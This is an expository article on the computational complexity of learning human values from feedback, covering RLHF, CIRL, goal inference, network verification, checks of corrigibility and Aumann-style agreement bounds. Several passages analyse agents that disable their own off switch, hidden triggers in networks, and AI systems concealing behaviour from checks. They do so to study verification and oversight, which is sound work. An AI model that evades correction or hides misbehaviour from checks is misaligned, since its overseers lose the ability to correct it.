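# The complexity of learning human values from feedback: what hardness results for agreement do and do not show

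## How the difficulty of learning values is measured

Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how much a task requires of resources such as computing time, memory, messages, examples and questions. AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act as people want them to. Nobody can write down in full what people want, so developers have AI systems learn it from human feedback. Complexity theory can be used to study how much feedback that takes and whether any feasible amount would be enough. Some researchers have answered with hardness theorems, which are proofs that a version of the task requires at least a certain amount of some resource. How far such a theorem limits the methods developers actually use depends on which resource it concerns and on its assumptions.

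### Learning from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano and colleagues pioneered it in 2017, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), by training game-playing and robotic agents on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. For language models the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three stages:

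1. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people state which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, that is, a function that predicts how people would score an answer.
3. Developers train the language model to write answers that score well on the reward model, with a penalty for straying from the model that came out of the first stage.

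The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the penalty as β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model is than the old one to write an answer, and developers subtract this from the answer's score. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times likelier loses about 0.23 points. In production, developers repeat the whole process, collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model as the language model changes.

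The second stage needs some assumption that connects what people choose to what they value. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the probability that a person prefers a is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A gap of 3 points raises it to 0.95, and a gap of zero lowers it to 0.5. Developers use the formula in reverse to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 73 out of 100 people preferred a, the best estimate of the gap is log(73/27), or about 1.

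A single comparison does not record how strongly the person felt. The model estimates strength only from how often people choose each option, so it treats a mild but unanimous preference as a strong one. This link between frequency and strength is an assumption that may not hold for real people. Theorists usually simplify further and treat the person as an oracle, a source that answers questions and whose inner workings are ignored. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the oracle can be a human labeller or a scoring program, and the mathematics is the same for both.

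### Four costs

Communication complexity is the least number of bits that the parties must exchange to complete a task, regardless of how much each computes in private. Suppose two people each hold a list of a million yes-or-no answers and want to know whether the lists are identical. To be certain, they must exchange about a million bits in the worst case, which is about as many as it takes to send one whole list. If they accept a 1% chance of error, they need fewer than a hundred bits. Each treats their list as one large number. The first person divides their number by a random prime of at most ten digits and sends the prime and the remainder. The second checks whether their own number leaves the same remainder. Allowing a small chance of error can therefore greatly reduce the communication required. This matters for theorems on agreement, which descend from Robert Aumann's theorem about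 two people who share a prior, because many of them include tolerances for error.

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs when it does not choose them, and query complexity is the number of questions it needs when it chooses what to ask. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a heating dial runs from 0 to 1, and a person finds every setting above some hidden threshold too high and every setting below it too low. A learner who can choose questions starts at 0.5, hears "too high", tries 0.25, and keeps halving the interval. After seven questions the interval is 1/128 wide, which is less than 0.01. A learner who only sees verdicts on random settings needs some of them to land close to the threshold on both sides. With n examples, the nearest ones on either side of the threshold are about 2/n apart on average, so the same precision takes around 200 examples. A precision of 0.0001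 takes 14 questions or about 20,000 examples. In general, the number of questions grows like log(1/ε) and the number of examples like 1/ε, where ε is the precision.

This is the easiest case, because the person never errs. *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* describes that noiseless setting as very restrictive and seldom relevant in practice. One wrong answer at 0.5 permanently sends the halving search into the wrong half. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors are most likely where the questions are most useful, since people comparing two nearly equal answers choose almost at random. If the answers' scores differ by 0.1 points, a person picks the higher-scoring one with probability 0.525, and distinguishing that from a coin flip takes roughly a thousand or more independent replies. Ordinary RLHF is closer to learning from random examples than from chosen questions, because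 people compare whatever answers the model happened to write. A developer who picks the pairs deliberately is making queries.

The last measure is computing time, the number of elementary steps a computer takes as a function of the length n of its input. It is separate from the other three. A learner can have enough data to determine a rule and still have no practical way of finding it.

### Reading a bound

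An upper bound is a proof that some method can do the task with a given amount of resources, such as questions. A lower bound is a proof that every possible method, including those not yet invented, needs at least a given amount. For the dial, the upper bound is seven questions, because halving the interval with each question narrows it to a width of 0.01 or less in seven steps. The lower bound is also seven, because six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 64 cases and it takes 100 intervals of width 0.01 to cover the dial.

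Theorists usually state bounds only up to a constant factor. The amount of a resource needed, f(n), has an upper bound of O(g(n)) if there is a constant c such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for all large enough n. It has a lower bound of Ω(g(n)) if f(n) ≥ c·g(n) for some positive c and all large enough n.

A hardness theorem limits only the quantity it counts. Cake-cutting, a small problem in learning values, is a good example. Here n people with different tastes want to divide a cake so that each gets a share worth at least 1/n of the whole to that person. Whoever runs the division doesn't know their tastes, and may only ask what a slice is worth to someone or where that person would cut to get a slice of a given worth. Gasarch (2026) recounts in *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting* that Even and Paz found a method with O(n log n) cuts, and that Edmonds and Pruhs proved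 every method needs Ω(n log n) questions. In 2026 Arndt, Moseley, Im and Pruhs reduced the cuts to O(n), with O(n²) questions about worth. The lower bound still holds because it applies to questions, not cuts.

The constants that O and Ω hide can be enormous. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT, a logic problem, whose running time grows more slowly than most experts had thought possible. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input big enough to benefit from the improvement.

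Most bounds also concern the worst case, meaning the hardest input of a given size. For example, 3-SAT asks whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. No known method is fast on every such list, yet engineers routinely solve large ones. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on their complexity theory blog, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) grant that worst-case hardness could coexist with solvers that "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

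A worst-case upper bound on the difficulty of learning values is a strong guarantee because it holds for everyone. A worst-case lower bound shows only that some possible person, or some possible pair of starting beliefs, would be that hard to learn from. Whether actual people are like that is an empirical question. A bound for the typical case would need a probability distribution over the values people might have, and nobody has a well-founded one.

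### Complexity classes and reductions

A complexity class is a set of problems solvable within a stated limit on some resource. Six labels are enough to describe the results on alignment, and the last is for problems that can't be solved within any such limit.

| Label | What it means | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | A computer can solve the problem in polynomial time: n steps, or n², or n to some other fixed power | The shortest drive between two towns |
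| NP | A computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | A group of 300 mutual friends in a social network |
| PSPACE | A polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the computation runs | Whether the first player can force a win at Reversi, on a board of any size |
| EXP | A computer can solve the problem in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps | The same question for chess, on a board of any size |
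| NEXP | A computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long | Whether a set of patterned tiles can cover a square floor with all edges matching, given only the digits of the floor's side length |
| Undecidable | No program gets every case right, however long it runs | Whether a given program will ever finish |

The friends example comes from Fortnow and Gasarch. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly. But even a network of 1,000 people contains more than 10^260 groups of 300, and nobody knows a way to find the right kind of group that is much faster than trying them all. The problem in NP is the general one, where the size of the group is part of the input. In the floor example, thirty digits describe a floor of up to 10^60 tiles, so just reading a finished layout would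 take exponentially long.

Small changes in the rules can move a problem from one class to another. In *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) write that deciding whether a player of Super Mario Brothers can reach a given level is one of the hardest problems in NP, while other versions of the game are among the hardest in PSPACE and others are undecidable. Small changes to a formal model of alignment can also change the class of its problems. PSPACE, for instance, comes up in work on debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge.

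"Among the hardest" is defined precisely in terms of reductions. A reduction is a way to turn a solution of one problem into a solution of another. Suppose somebody had a fast method for finding 300 people who are all strangers to each other. To find 300 mutual friends in a social network, they could make every pair of friends strangers and every pair of strangers friends, then run the method. The 300 people it returned would be mutual friends in the original network. So finding strangers is at least as hard as finding friends. To show that a new problem is hard, one reduces a known hard problem to it, not the other way around. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The other classes have hard and complete problems in the same sense.

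Choosing which questions to ask can itself be NP-hard, so a learner that needs only a few questions may still need a great deal of computing to find them. Suppose the learner has a long list of N candidate rules instead of a dial, and one of the rules describes the person best. The learner can quickly find a plan that uses at most about log N times as many questions as the best possible plan, but improving on that factor is NP-hard in general.

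### Proved hardness and assumed hardness

Lower bounds on bits, samples and queries are usually unconditional. The dial argument is typical, since six answers carry too little information no matter how fast the computer is.

Lower bounds on computing time are much harder to prove, because the input already contains all the information needed and a proof must rule out every possible way of processing it. The classes in the table are nested, with P inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, PSPACE inside EXP, and EXP inside NEXP. Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP and that NP differs from NEXP, using theorems which show that a computer can solve more problems if given sufficiently more time. Most experts believe that each pair of neighbouring classes also differs, but nobody has proved it for any pair. An NP-complete problem is therefore hard only if P ≠ NP. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding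 Complexity Assumptions*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2016) acknowledged that the field lacks the tools to prove strong unconditional bounds and relies on assumptions like this one. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would soon disprove the bolder assumptions then in use.

Ten years later, several of these assumptions were refuted within a month, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) describe in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*. One was that no algorithm can find three numbers in a list that sum to zero in substantially fewer than n² steps. An Anthropic model found one that takes about n^1.9992 steps, and the assumed hardness of the 15 to 20 problems that theorists had tied to this one by reductions fell too. OpenAI's algorithm refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps for some positive c. Another well-known assumption, the Unique Games conjecture, turned out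 to be true.

Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) point out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that a result based on a refuted assumption loses its proof but may still be true, and someone may find another proof. They add that the new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because reducing that problem to 3-SAT increases the number of variables too much.

P ≠ NP has been neither proved nor refuted. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in it at 97% before the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted, 95% afterward, and 96% once AI systems had proved an algebraic analogue. An NP-hard alignment task is intractable only if P ≠ NP, so confidence that it is intractable should be about the same. An EXP-hard or NEXP-hard task is intractable regardless, because P provably differs from EXP. All of these results concern only the worst case.

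## Which complexity classes alignment tasks fall into

Researchers have classified the complexity of several alignment tasks. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models helping a person with unknown goals as a game between a human and a robot, and *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a faster way to solve it. Bernstein and colleagues had already classified the general problem of two cooperating agents with private information. Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues, who study human cognition, asked how hard it is to infer goals from behaviour. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) covers learners whose theories only partly describe the world. Katz and colleagues classified the task of checking a neural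 network, and Yao (2025) used a similar result in *The Alignment Trap* to argue that safe AI is impossible. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) asked whether anyone can check an arbitrary AI agent for all time.

The table below uses one new label, coNP, which is the counterpart of NP for "no" answers. When the answer to a problem in coNP is no, a computer can check a proof of that in polynomial time. For example, a single bad input proves that a network is not safe on every input. Like NP-hard problems, coNP-hard problems are intractable only if P ≠ NP.

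| Task | Formal problem | Class | Assumptions | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helping a person whose goals are unknown | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | In PSPACE; reduces to a single-agent problem that is PSPACE-complete | Limited number of steps; the robot has no private information | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues; Malik and colleagues |
| The same, with private information on both sides | Decentralised, partially observed decision problem | NEXP-complete | Limited number of steps; two or more agents | Bernstein and colleagues |
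| Inferring goals from behaviour | Most probable combination of goals, given the actions | NP-hard | Any combination of goals is possible | Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues |
| Fitting a rule to inconsistent labels | Agnostic learning; robust bandits | Often NP-hard; polynomial for linear robust bandits | No rule need fit perfectly | Kosoy and Pathak |
| Checking a trained network | Does every input give an acceptable output? | coNP-complete | The answer must be exact | Katz and colleagues; Yao |
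| Checking any agent for all time | Could the agent ever misbehave? | Undecidable | Any program counts as an agent | Nayebi |
| Checking any agent for a limited time | Could it misbehave within H steps? | Randomised polynomial time if the check may miss rare failures; coNP-hard if not | H is at most polynomial | Nayebi |

### Helping a person whose goals are unknown

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot has to infer it from what the human does. In Malik and colleagues' example, the two prepare a meal together, and the robot doesn't know whether the human wants a sandwich or tomato soup. At every step, each player can add bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing.

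Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a partially observed decision problem, in which a single agent acts without seeing the whole situation. The reduction merges the two players into one planner. At each step the planner picks an action for the robot and a rule for the human, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". With two recipes and four actions for each player, there are 4² = 16 rules, so the planner has 4 × 16 = 64 choices. With ten recipes it has over four million.

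Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the single-agent problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is at most polynomial. CIRL is also in PSPACE, but this doesn't follow directly from their result, because the reduction can make the problem exponentially larger. The search takes a very long time but needs little memory, because a computer can try the planner's choices one after another and reuse the same memory for each. It only has to store one rule per step of the game, and each rule is a list with one entry per recipe.

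Finding the best joint strategy can be hard even when the person and the robot each move only once. Suppose a person has one of 1,000 possible tastes and can only press one of ten buttons. The robot then cooks one of 500 dishes. The best strategy assigns a dish to each button so that the ten dishes satisfy as many of the tastes as possible. There are more than 10^20 such menus, and finding the best one is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard.

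Malik and colleagues' method avoids searching through the exponential number of rules. It plans backward from the end of the game, so at each step it already has the robot's reply to anything the human might do. It can then calculate the human's best action for each recipe directly, and the planner only has to choose among the robot's four actions. The method also works for humans who make mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends on how valuable that action is to them.

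The number of plans still grows very quickly with the number of steps, because each plan consists of an action and a follow-up plan for each of the four things the human might do next. There are 4 plans for one step, 1,024 for two and about 4.4 trillion for three, before the method discards those that can't be best. An exponential speed-up can be very useful and still leave a problem in the same complexity class.

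The general problem is harder because both agents have private information. If each agent has a sensor with two possible readings per step, then after 30 steps it may have seen any of about a billion sequences, and a joint strategy has to specify an action for each one. In CIRL, the human sees everything the robot observes, so the planner can work from their shared history. A robot with a private camera would break that assumption. Since the general problem is NEXP-complete, it is intractable whether or not P = NP. These results concern finding the best possible joint strategy. RLHF does not look for one, and an assistant can be useful without it.

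### Inferring goals from behaviour

The human in CIRL may act to teach the robot, but often an observer has to work out what people want from actions that weren't meant to teach. In the usual model, the observer has a theory of how goals lead to actions and must find the combination of goals that best explains what a person did. Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues showed that this task is NP-hard in general.

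A reduction from 3-SAT illustrates why inferring a person's wants from her actions can be hard. Suppose a woman may have any combination of 60 wants, which gives about 10^18 possibilities, and each of her actions makes sense only if at least one of three conditions holds. For example, she buys a concert ticket only if she likes the band, wants to please her brother or doesn't want to stay at home. Each action then corresponds to one clause in a 3-SAT problem, so an observer who could always find wants that explain all her actions could solve 3-SAT. Estimating the best explanation's probability only roughly does not help, because the observer still has to distinguish a possible explanation from an impossible one.

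The task gets much easier when a person has few goals at once. If the woman never has more than three of the 60 wants at once, there are only 36,051 combinations, and a computer can check them all. Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues looked for restrictions like this to explain how people infer each other's goals so quickly. That people can do it at all suggests that everyday cases are restricted in some such way. It is less clear that a person's values as a whole are, since many of them may affect a single decision.

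### Fitting a rule to inconsistent feedback

In the goal-inference model, the true goal is among the candidates the observer considers, which learning theorists call the realizable case. Human feedback rarely fits this assumption, because people contradict themselves and each other. Agnostic learning drops the assumption, and the learner only has to find a rule that does about as well as the best candidate.

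Suppose a learner gives each feature of an answer a weight, adds up the weights and approves the answer if the total is high enough. If some choice of weights agrees with all of 1,000 labels, a computer can find one quickly. If the best choice gets ten labels wrong, the learner doesn't know which ten to ignore, and there are about 10^23 ways to pick them. Finding the weights with the fewest errors is NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak note many natural examples where the realizable version, in which some rule fits every label, is easy and the agnostic version, in which there may be no such rule, is intractable. They cite work by Amit Daniely, who showed that learning linear rules agnostically stays hard even if the learner may output any kind of rule, though his proof needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

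Developers who fit reward models mostly avoid this problem by using the Bradley-Terry model instead of minimizing the number of errors. If the scores are weighted sums of features, a computer can find the maximum-likelihood weights in polynomial time, however much the labels conflict. These weights may disagree with more labels than necessary. If a neural network produces the scores, finding the maximum-likelihood weights in polynomial time is no longer guaranteed, although training usually works well in practice.

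Kosoy and Pathak consider a learner that also has to act. They point out that an AI system surrounded by people and other AI systems as complex as itself can't have a complete model of them, so the realizable case is out of reach. In their setting, called robust bandits, each of the learner's hypotheses describes the world only in part. One hypothesis is true, and an adversary controls whatever it leaves open. In each round:

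1. The learner picks an option.
2. The adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that option.
3. The learner sees an outcome and receives the reward for it.

The learner's regret is how much less it earns than it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. For a linear version of the problem, Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time method whose regret after T rounds grows roughly as √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. After a million rounds, it is 0.001 per round.

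The method keeps an ellipsoid of average outcomes that it treats as possible. It picks the option with the best worst case against an adversary choosing within that set, with a penalty for outcomes outside it. When the observed averages stray too far, it enlarges the set. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only like log T.

This works when the options and the outcomes each form a ball. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), if the options form a shape with flat faces, or if the formula linking options, outcomes and hypotheses is slightly more complicated. In these cases, picking the best option is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where picking the best option is easy with that knowledge but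 learning is hard. Whether the problem is tractable thus depends on fine details of its geometry, and nobody has shown that learning human values has a geometry that makes it tractable.

### Checking a trained network

A developer could also write a specification and check whether a trained network meets it on every input. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding a violation is NP-complete for a common type of network, which makes confirming that there is none coNP-complete. The problem is this hard because networks can evaluate logical formulas. For inputs that are 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only if both x and y are 1, and 1 − x reverses a value. Any formula can be built by combining these operations. Checking that the resulting network outputs 1 on all such inputs therefore amounts to checking that the formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true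 however its variables are set, which is coNP-complete.

Yao makes essentially the same reduction. It starts from a formula with m variables and builds a policy that acts safely on settings that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The reduction is sound, but Yao presents it as one of five "pillars of impossibility" meant to show that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction, and the proofs of most of the other pillars fail.

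Yao claims that checking stays hard when a few errors are acceptable, and expects society to demand an error rate below one in a billion. The proof requires a tolerance below 2^(−m), where m is the number of input bits, because a policy that fails on a single input has that error rate. For a tolerance of one in a billion, m can be at most 29. That allows about 540 million possible inputs, and a computer can test them all.

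For larger m the proof doesn't apply, and the developer can test random inputs. If a policy fails at rate p, the probability that it passes n independent tests is about e^(−np), which is below 5% once n reaches 3/p. Three billion tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. The test inputs would have to resemble those the policy receives in use, which is a serious practical problem but not one of computational complexity.

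Yao's proof that safe networks have measure zero, and so that a random network has no chance of being safe, is wrong. Yao shows that small changes to a network's weights can reduce its safety margin, and concludes that some changes will push the margin below the required level. But Yao also assumes that the margin changes continuously, so a network whose margin exceeds the requirement stays safe under all small enough changes. The safe networks around it therefore fill a region of nonzero measure. Yao extends the claim to every error tolerance by treating the policies that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a strict one, which is backward. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the 1% threshold.

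Two more of Yao's theorems fail simple checks. To show that some flaws survive any alignment technique and are nearly impossible to find, Yao builds a policy with a cryptographic trigger, but the trigger fires on about half of all inputs. Twenty random tests would miss it only about once in a million attempts. A technique that replaces every policy with one that always gives a safe refusal is useless, but it never fails in Yao's sense, which contradicts the second theorem, that every technique fails on some policy. Yao gives only a verbal argument that training for capability works against safety.

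### Checking any agent for all time

A typical network computes each output in a fixed number of steps, but an agent can keep running indefinitely. Nayebi is concerned with corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown, and asks whether a given agent in a given environment has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. No program can answer this correctly for every agent. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish:

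1. Suppose somebody had a checker that could take any agent and its environment and always determine correctly whether the agent might ever misbehave.
2. Take any program P. Write an agent that runs P one step at a time and does nothing else in the meantime. If P finishes, the agent disables its own off switch.
3. Run the checker on this agent, in an environment where nothing happens. The agent misbehaves if P finishes, and never misbehaves otherwise. The checker's answer therefore reveals whether P finishes.
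4. Since P could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem.

Alan Turing's work in 1936 showed that no program can always correctly predict whether a given program finishes on a given input. If such a program H existed, we could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of a program and use H to predict whether that program finishes when given its own text as input. D would then run forever if H predicts "finishes" and stop if H predicts "runs forever". When given its own text, D would do the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about D and therefore can't exist.

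P can be a very simple program that tests the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The checker would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture to certify an agent that runs this program.

Neither faster computers nor a proof that P = NP would change this result. Nayebi also extends it to checkers that get help from oversight methods such as debate and amplification. But the theorem only rules out a checker that works for every possible agent. For example, it is easy to verify that an agent with no way to reach its off switch will never disable it, whatever program the agent runs. In the same paper, Nayebi designs an agent that ranks deference to humans above its other objectives and proves directly that it is corrigible under stated assumptions. The undecidability result matters for agents that someone else may have built or modified.

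Nayebi then argues that checks over a limited number of steps, H, run in randomised polynomial time, meaning a computer using random numbers can get the answer right with high probability. The proof does not quite support this. Nayebi defines an agent as safe if its probability of misbehaving within H steps is exactly zero, but the proposed check runs the agent many times and passes it if the estimated failure rate is below one quarter. An agent that misbehaves in one run in ten would usually pass.

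A quick check that meets the definition probably doesn't exist. An agent could set the variables of a formula at random and misbehave if the formula comes out false. Its probability of misbehaving would be zero if and only if the formula is a tautology, so an exact check is coNP-hard even over a short horizon. If such a check ran in randomised polynomial time, every problem in NP could be solved in randomised polynomial time, which most experts think is impossible. Sampling can still rule out failure rates above a chosen level. By the earlier 3/p rule, 3,000 clean runs give 95% confidence that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one run in a thousand.

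### What a class label leaves out

A problem's complexity class describes how hard its worst instances become as they grow, but a developer checking one network has a single instance of fixed size, which may be easy. Katz and colleagues tested their checking program, Reluplex, on networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 of the units that make checking hard, so a search through every on-off pattern of those units would have involved up to 2^300 cases. Reluplex still proved several properties of the networks. This is only mildly encouraging for language models, because they are vastly larger and nobody can write a complete specification of good behaviour for them.

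Yao argues that the worst case is the right one to consider for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goals will search for edge cases and exploit them. That is a good reason to worry about the worst input to a given network, but coNP-completeness is about the networks that are hardest to check, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such networks. Someone who wanted to hide a trigger in a network might well produce one on purpose. CoNP-completeness is therefore more relevant to sabotage, or to an AI system that tries to conceal its own behaviour, than to honest mistakes in training.

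### Hardness that depends on an assumption

PSPACE-complete tasks, like NP-hard ones, are intractable only under an unproved assumption. For PSPACE-complete tasks, the assumption is P ≠ PSPACE, which is safer than P ≠ NP because P ≠ NP implies it.

Such assumptions can fail, as the 3SUM hypothesis did in October 2026. The algorithm that refuted it also refuted the hypothesis that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows how to do it in about n^2.9995 steps.

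Theorists had earlier reduced both problems to a third, finding triangles in sparse networks, to show that the triangle problem was hard. Many came to see it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. Then Anthropic's model Claude found a fast method for a lopsided version of it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that a reduction is itself an algorithm, and the existing reductions turned Claude's method into fast methods for the other two problems.

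The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n², ignoring constants. But the hypotheses had ruled out any such improvement in the exponent. P ≠ NP is a much less precise claim, and refuting it would take a far more surprising result, a polynomial-time algorithm for a problem where the known methods take far longer. A polynomial-time method for the general version of goal inference would be enough. Fortnow and Gasarch note that tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in the sense that either all of them have fast algorithms or none do. The long failure to find a fast algorithm for any of them is therefore evidence that none of them has one.

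P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent, a quantity much like the determinant of a matrix, can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. It is unknown whether this will help with P versus NP.

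## Agreement between two agents who share a prior

A person and an AI system may disagree about how good an outcome would be, and each may know things the other doesn't. Researchers have studied how much two such agents must tell each other before they agree. The main bounds are on the number of messages rather than computing time, so they hold whether or not P = NP. In the simplest case, the two agents share a prior, meaning they would assign the same probability to everything if neither had private evidence.

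### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on. The theorem also assumes that both people are Bayesian, meaning they revise their probabilities by the laws of probability when they learn something.

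Suppose a parcel will arrive in one of four weeks, each equally likely. Alice knows only whether it will come in the first two weeks or the last two. Bob knows only whether it will come in week 4. Their office is closed in weeks 1 and 4, and both want to estimate the probability that the parcel will arrive while the office is closed.

| Week of arrival | Weeks Alice considers possible | Alice's estimate | Weeks Bob considers possible | Bob's estimate |
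| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

Each person's grouping of the weeks is a knowledge partition. Alice's groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}.

If the parcel is due in week 1, Alice's estimate is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. Bob knows that Alice's estimate is 1/2 in any week. Alice knows that the parcel isn't due in week 4, so Bob's estimate must be 1/3. This disagreement doesn't contradict the theorem, because the estimates aren't common knowledge. As far as Bob knows, the parcel could be due in week 3, in which case Alice couldn't tell whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

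Alice and Bob resolve the disagreement by taking turns stating their probabilities. Alice says 1/2, and Bob learns nothing from this. Bob says 1/3, which rules out week 4. Alice already knew that, but Bob didn't know that she knew. If the parcel were due in week 3, she would now be certain of it and would say 0. She says 1/2 again, so Bob rules out week 3 and moves to 1/2 himself.

The proof of the theorem is short. The smallest set of weeks that is common knowledge consists of whole groups from Alice's partition, and also of whole groups from Bob's. If Alice's estimate is common knowledge, it is the same number p in each of her groups in this set, so the probability of the event across the whole set is p. By the same reasoning, this probability also equals Bob's estimate, q, so p = q.

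Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two agents with finite partitions who keep stating and revising their estimates always end up agreeing. They also constructed, for any number n, a case in which the agents repeat their conflicting estimates unchanged for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n.

The theorem's assumptions are stronger than they look. Alice can learn from Bob's estimate only if she knows which evidence would have led him to it, so each agent must know the other's partition. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* adds that the assumptions must hold in every situation the agents consider possible, or be common knowledge themselves. The paper objects that the usual arguments for these assumptions show at most that they hold in the actual situation.

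### How long the conversation takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson asked how many messages the agents must exchange to agree. He had conjectured that honest, rational people might fail to agree simply because the conversation would take far too long, but he proved that it need not.

Let f be the quantity the agents want to estimate, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They agree within ε and δ if their expectations of f differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Aaronson proved that if they take turns stating their current expectations, they agree in this sense after at most 1/(δε²) messages. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the bound is 1,000 messages, regardless of how much each agent knows.

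The proof tracks the mean square of the agents' expectations, which is the squared expectation averaged over all possible situations, weighted by the prior. The mean square rises as an agent becomes better informed. For example, if f is 0 or 1 depending on a fair coin toss, an agent who hasn't seen the coin always says 1/2, so the mean square is 1/4. An agent who has seen it says 0 or 1, so the mean square is 1/2.

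1. Alice states her expectation, a. Bob takes it into account and arrives at a new expectation, b.
2. Over all the situations in which Alice would say a, the average of f is a. Bob's information splits those situations into smaller groups, and b is the average of f within one group. So b averages out to a.
3. It follows that the mean of b² equals the mean of a² plus the mean of (b − a)². For example, if a is 0.5 and b is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, the mean of b² is 0.29, which is 0.25 + 0.04.
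4. If the agents don't yet agree within ε and δ, then b differs from a by more than ε with probability greater than δ. The mean square therefore rises by more than δε².
5. Bob states b, and the same reasoning applies to Alice's next expectation. The mean square keeps rising by more than δε² per message until they agree.
6. Expectations lie between 0 and 1, so the mean square can't exceed 1. That leaves room for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

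With ε = δ = 0.1, each message that leaves the agents in disagreement adds more than 0.001. The argument can be tightened a little, because the total rise can't exceed the variance of f, which is at most 1/4. So 250 messages are enough.

Step 2 has a strange consequence in Aaronson's example, where Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050 and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. Before Alice tells Bob her estimate, she should expect it to raise his to 90% on average, though people in real arguments hardly ever expect to persuade each other so fully.

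An expectation is a real number, so a single message could carry an unlimited amount of information. Aaronson addressed this with a version in which each message takes only 2 bits. Both agents track what an onlooker, Charlie, would expect if he heard only the conversation. The speaker says "high" if their own expectation is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. The number of messages is at most 3,072/(δε²), or about three million at ε = δ = 0.1. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant.

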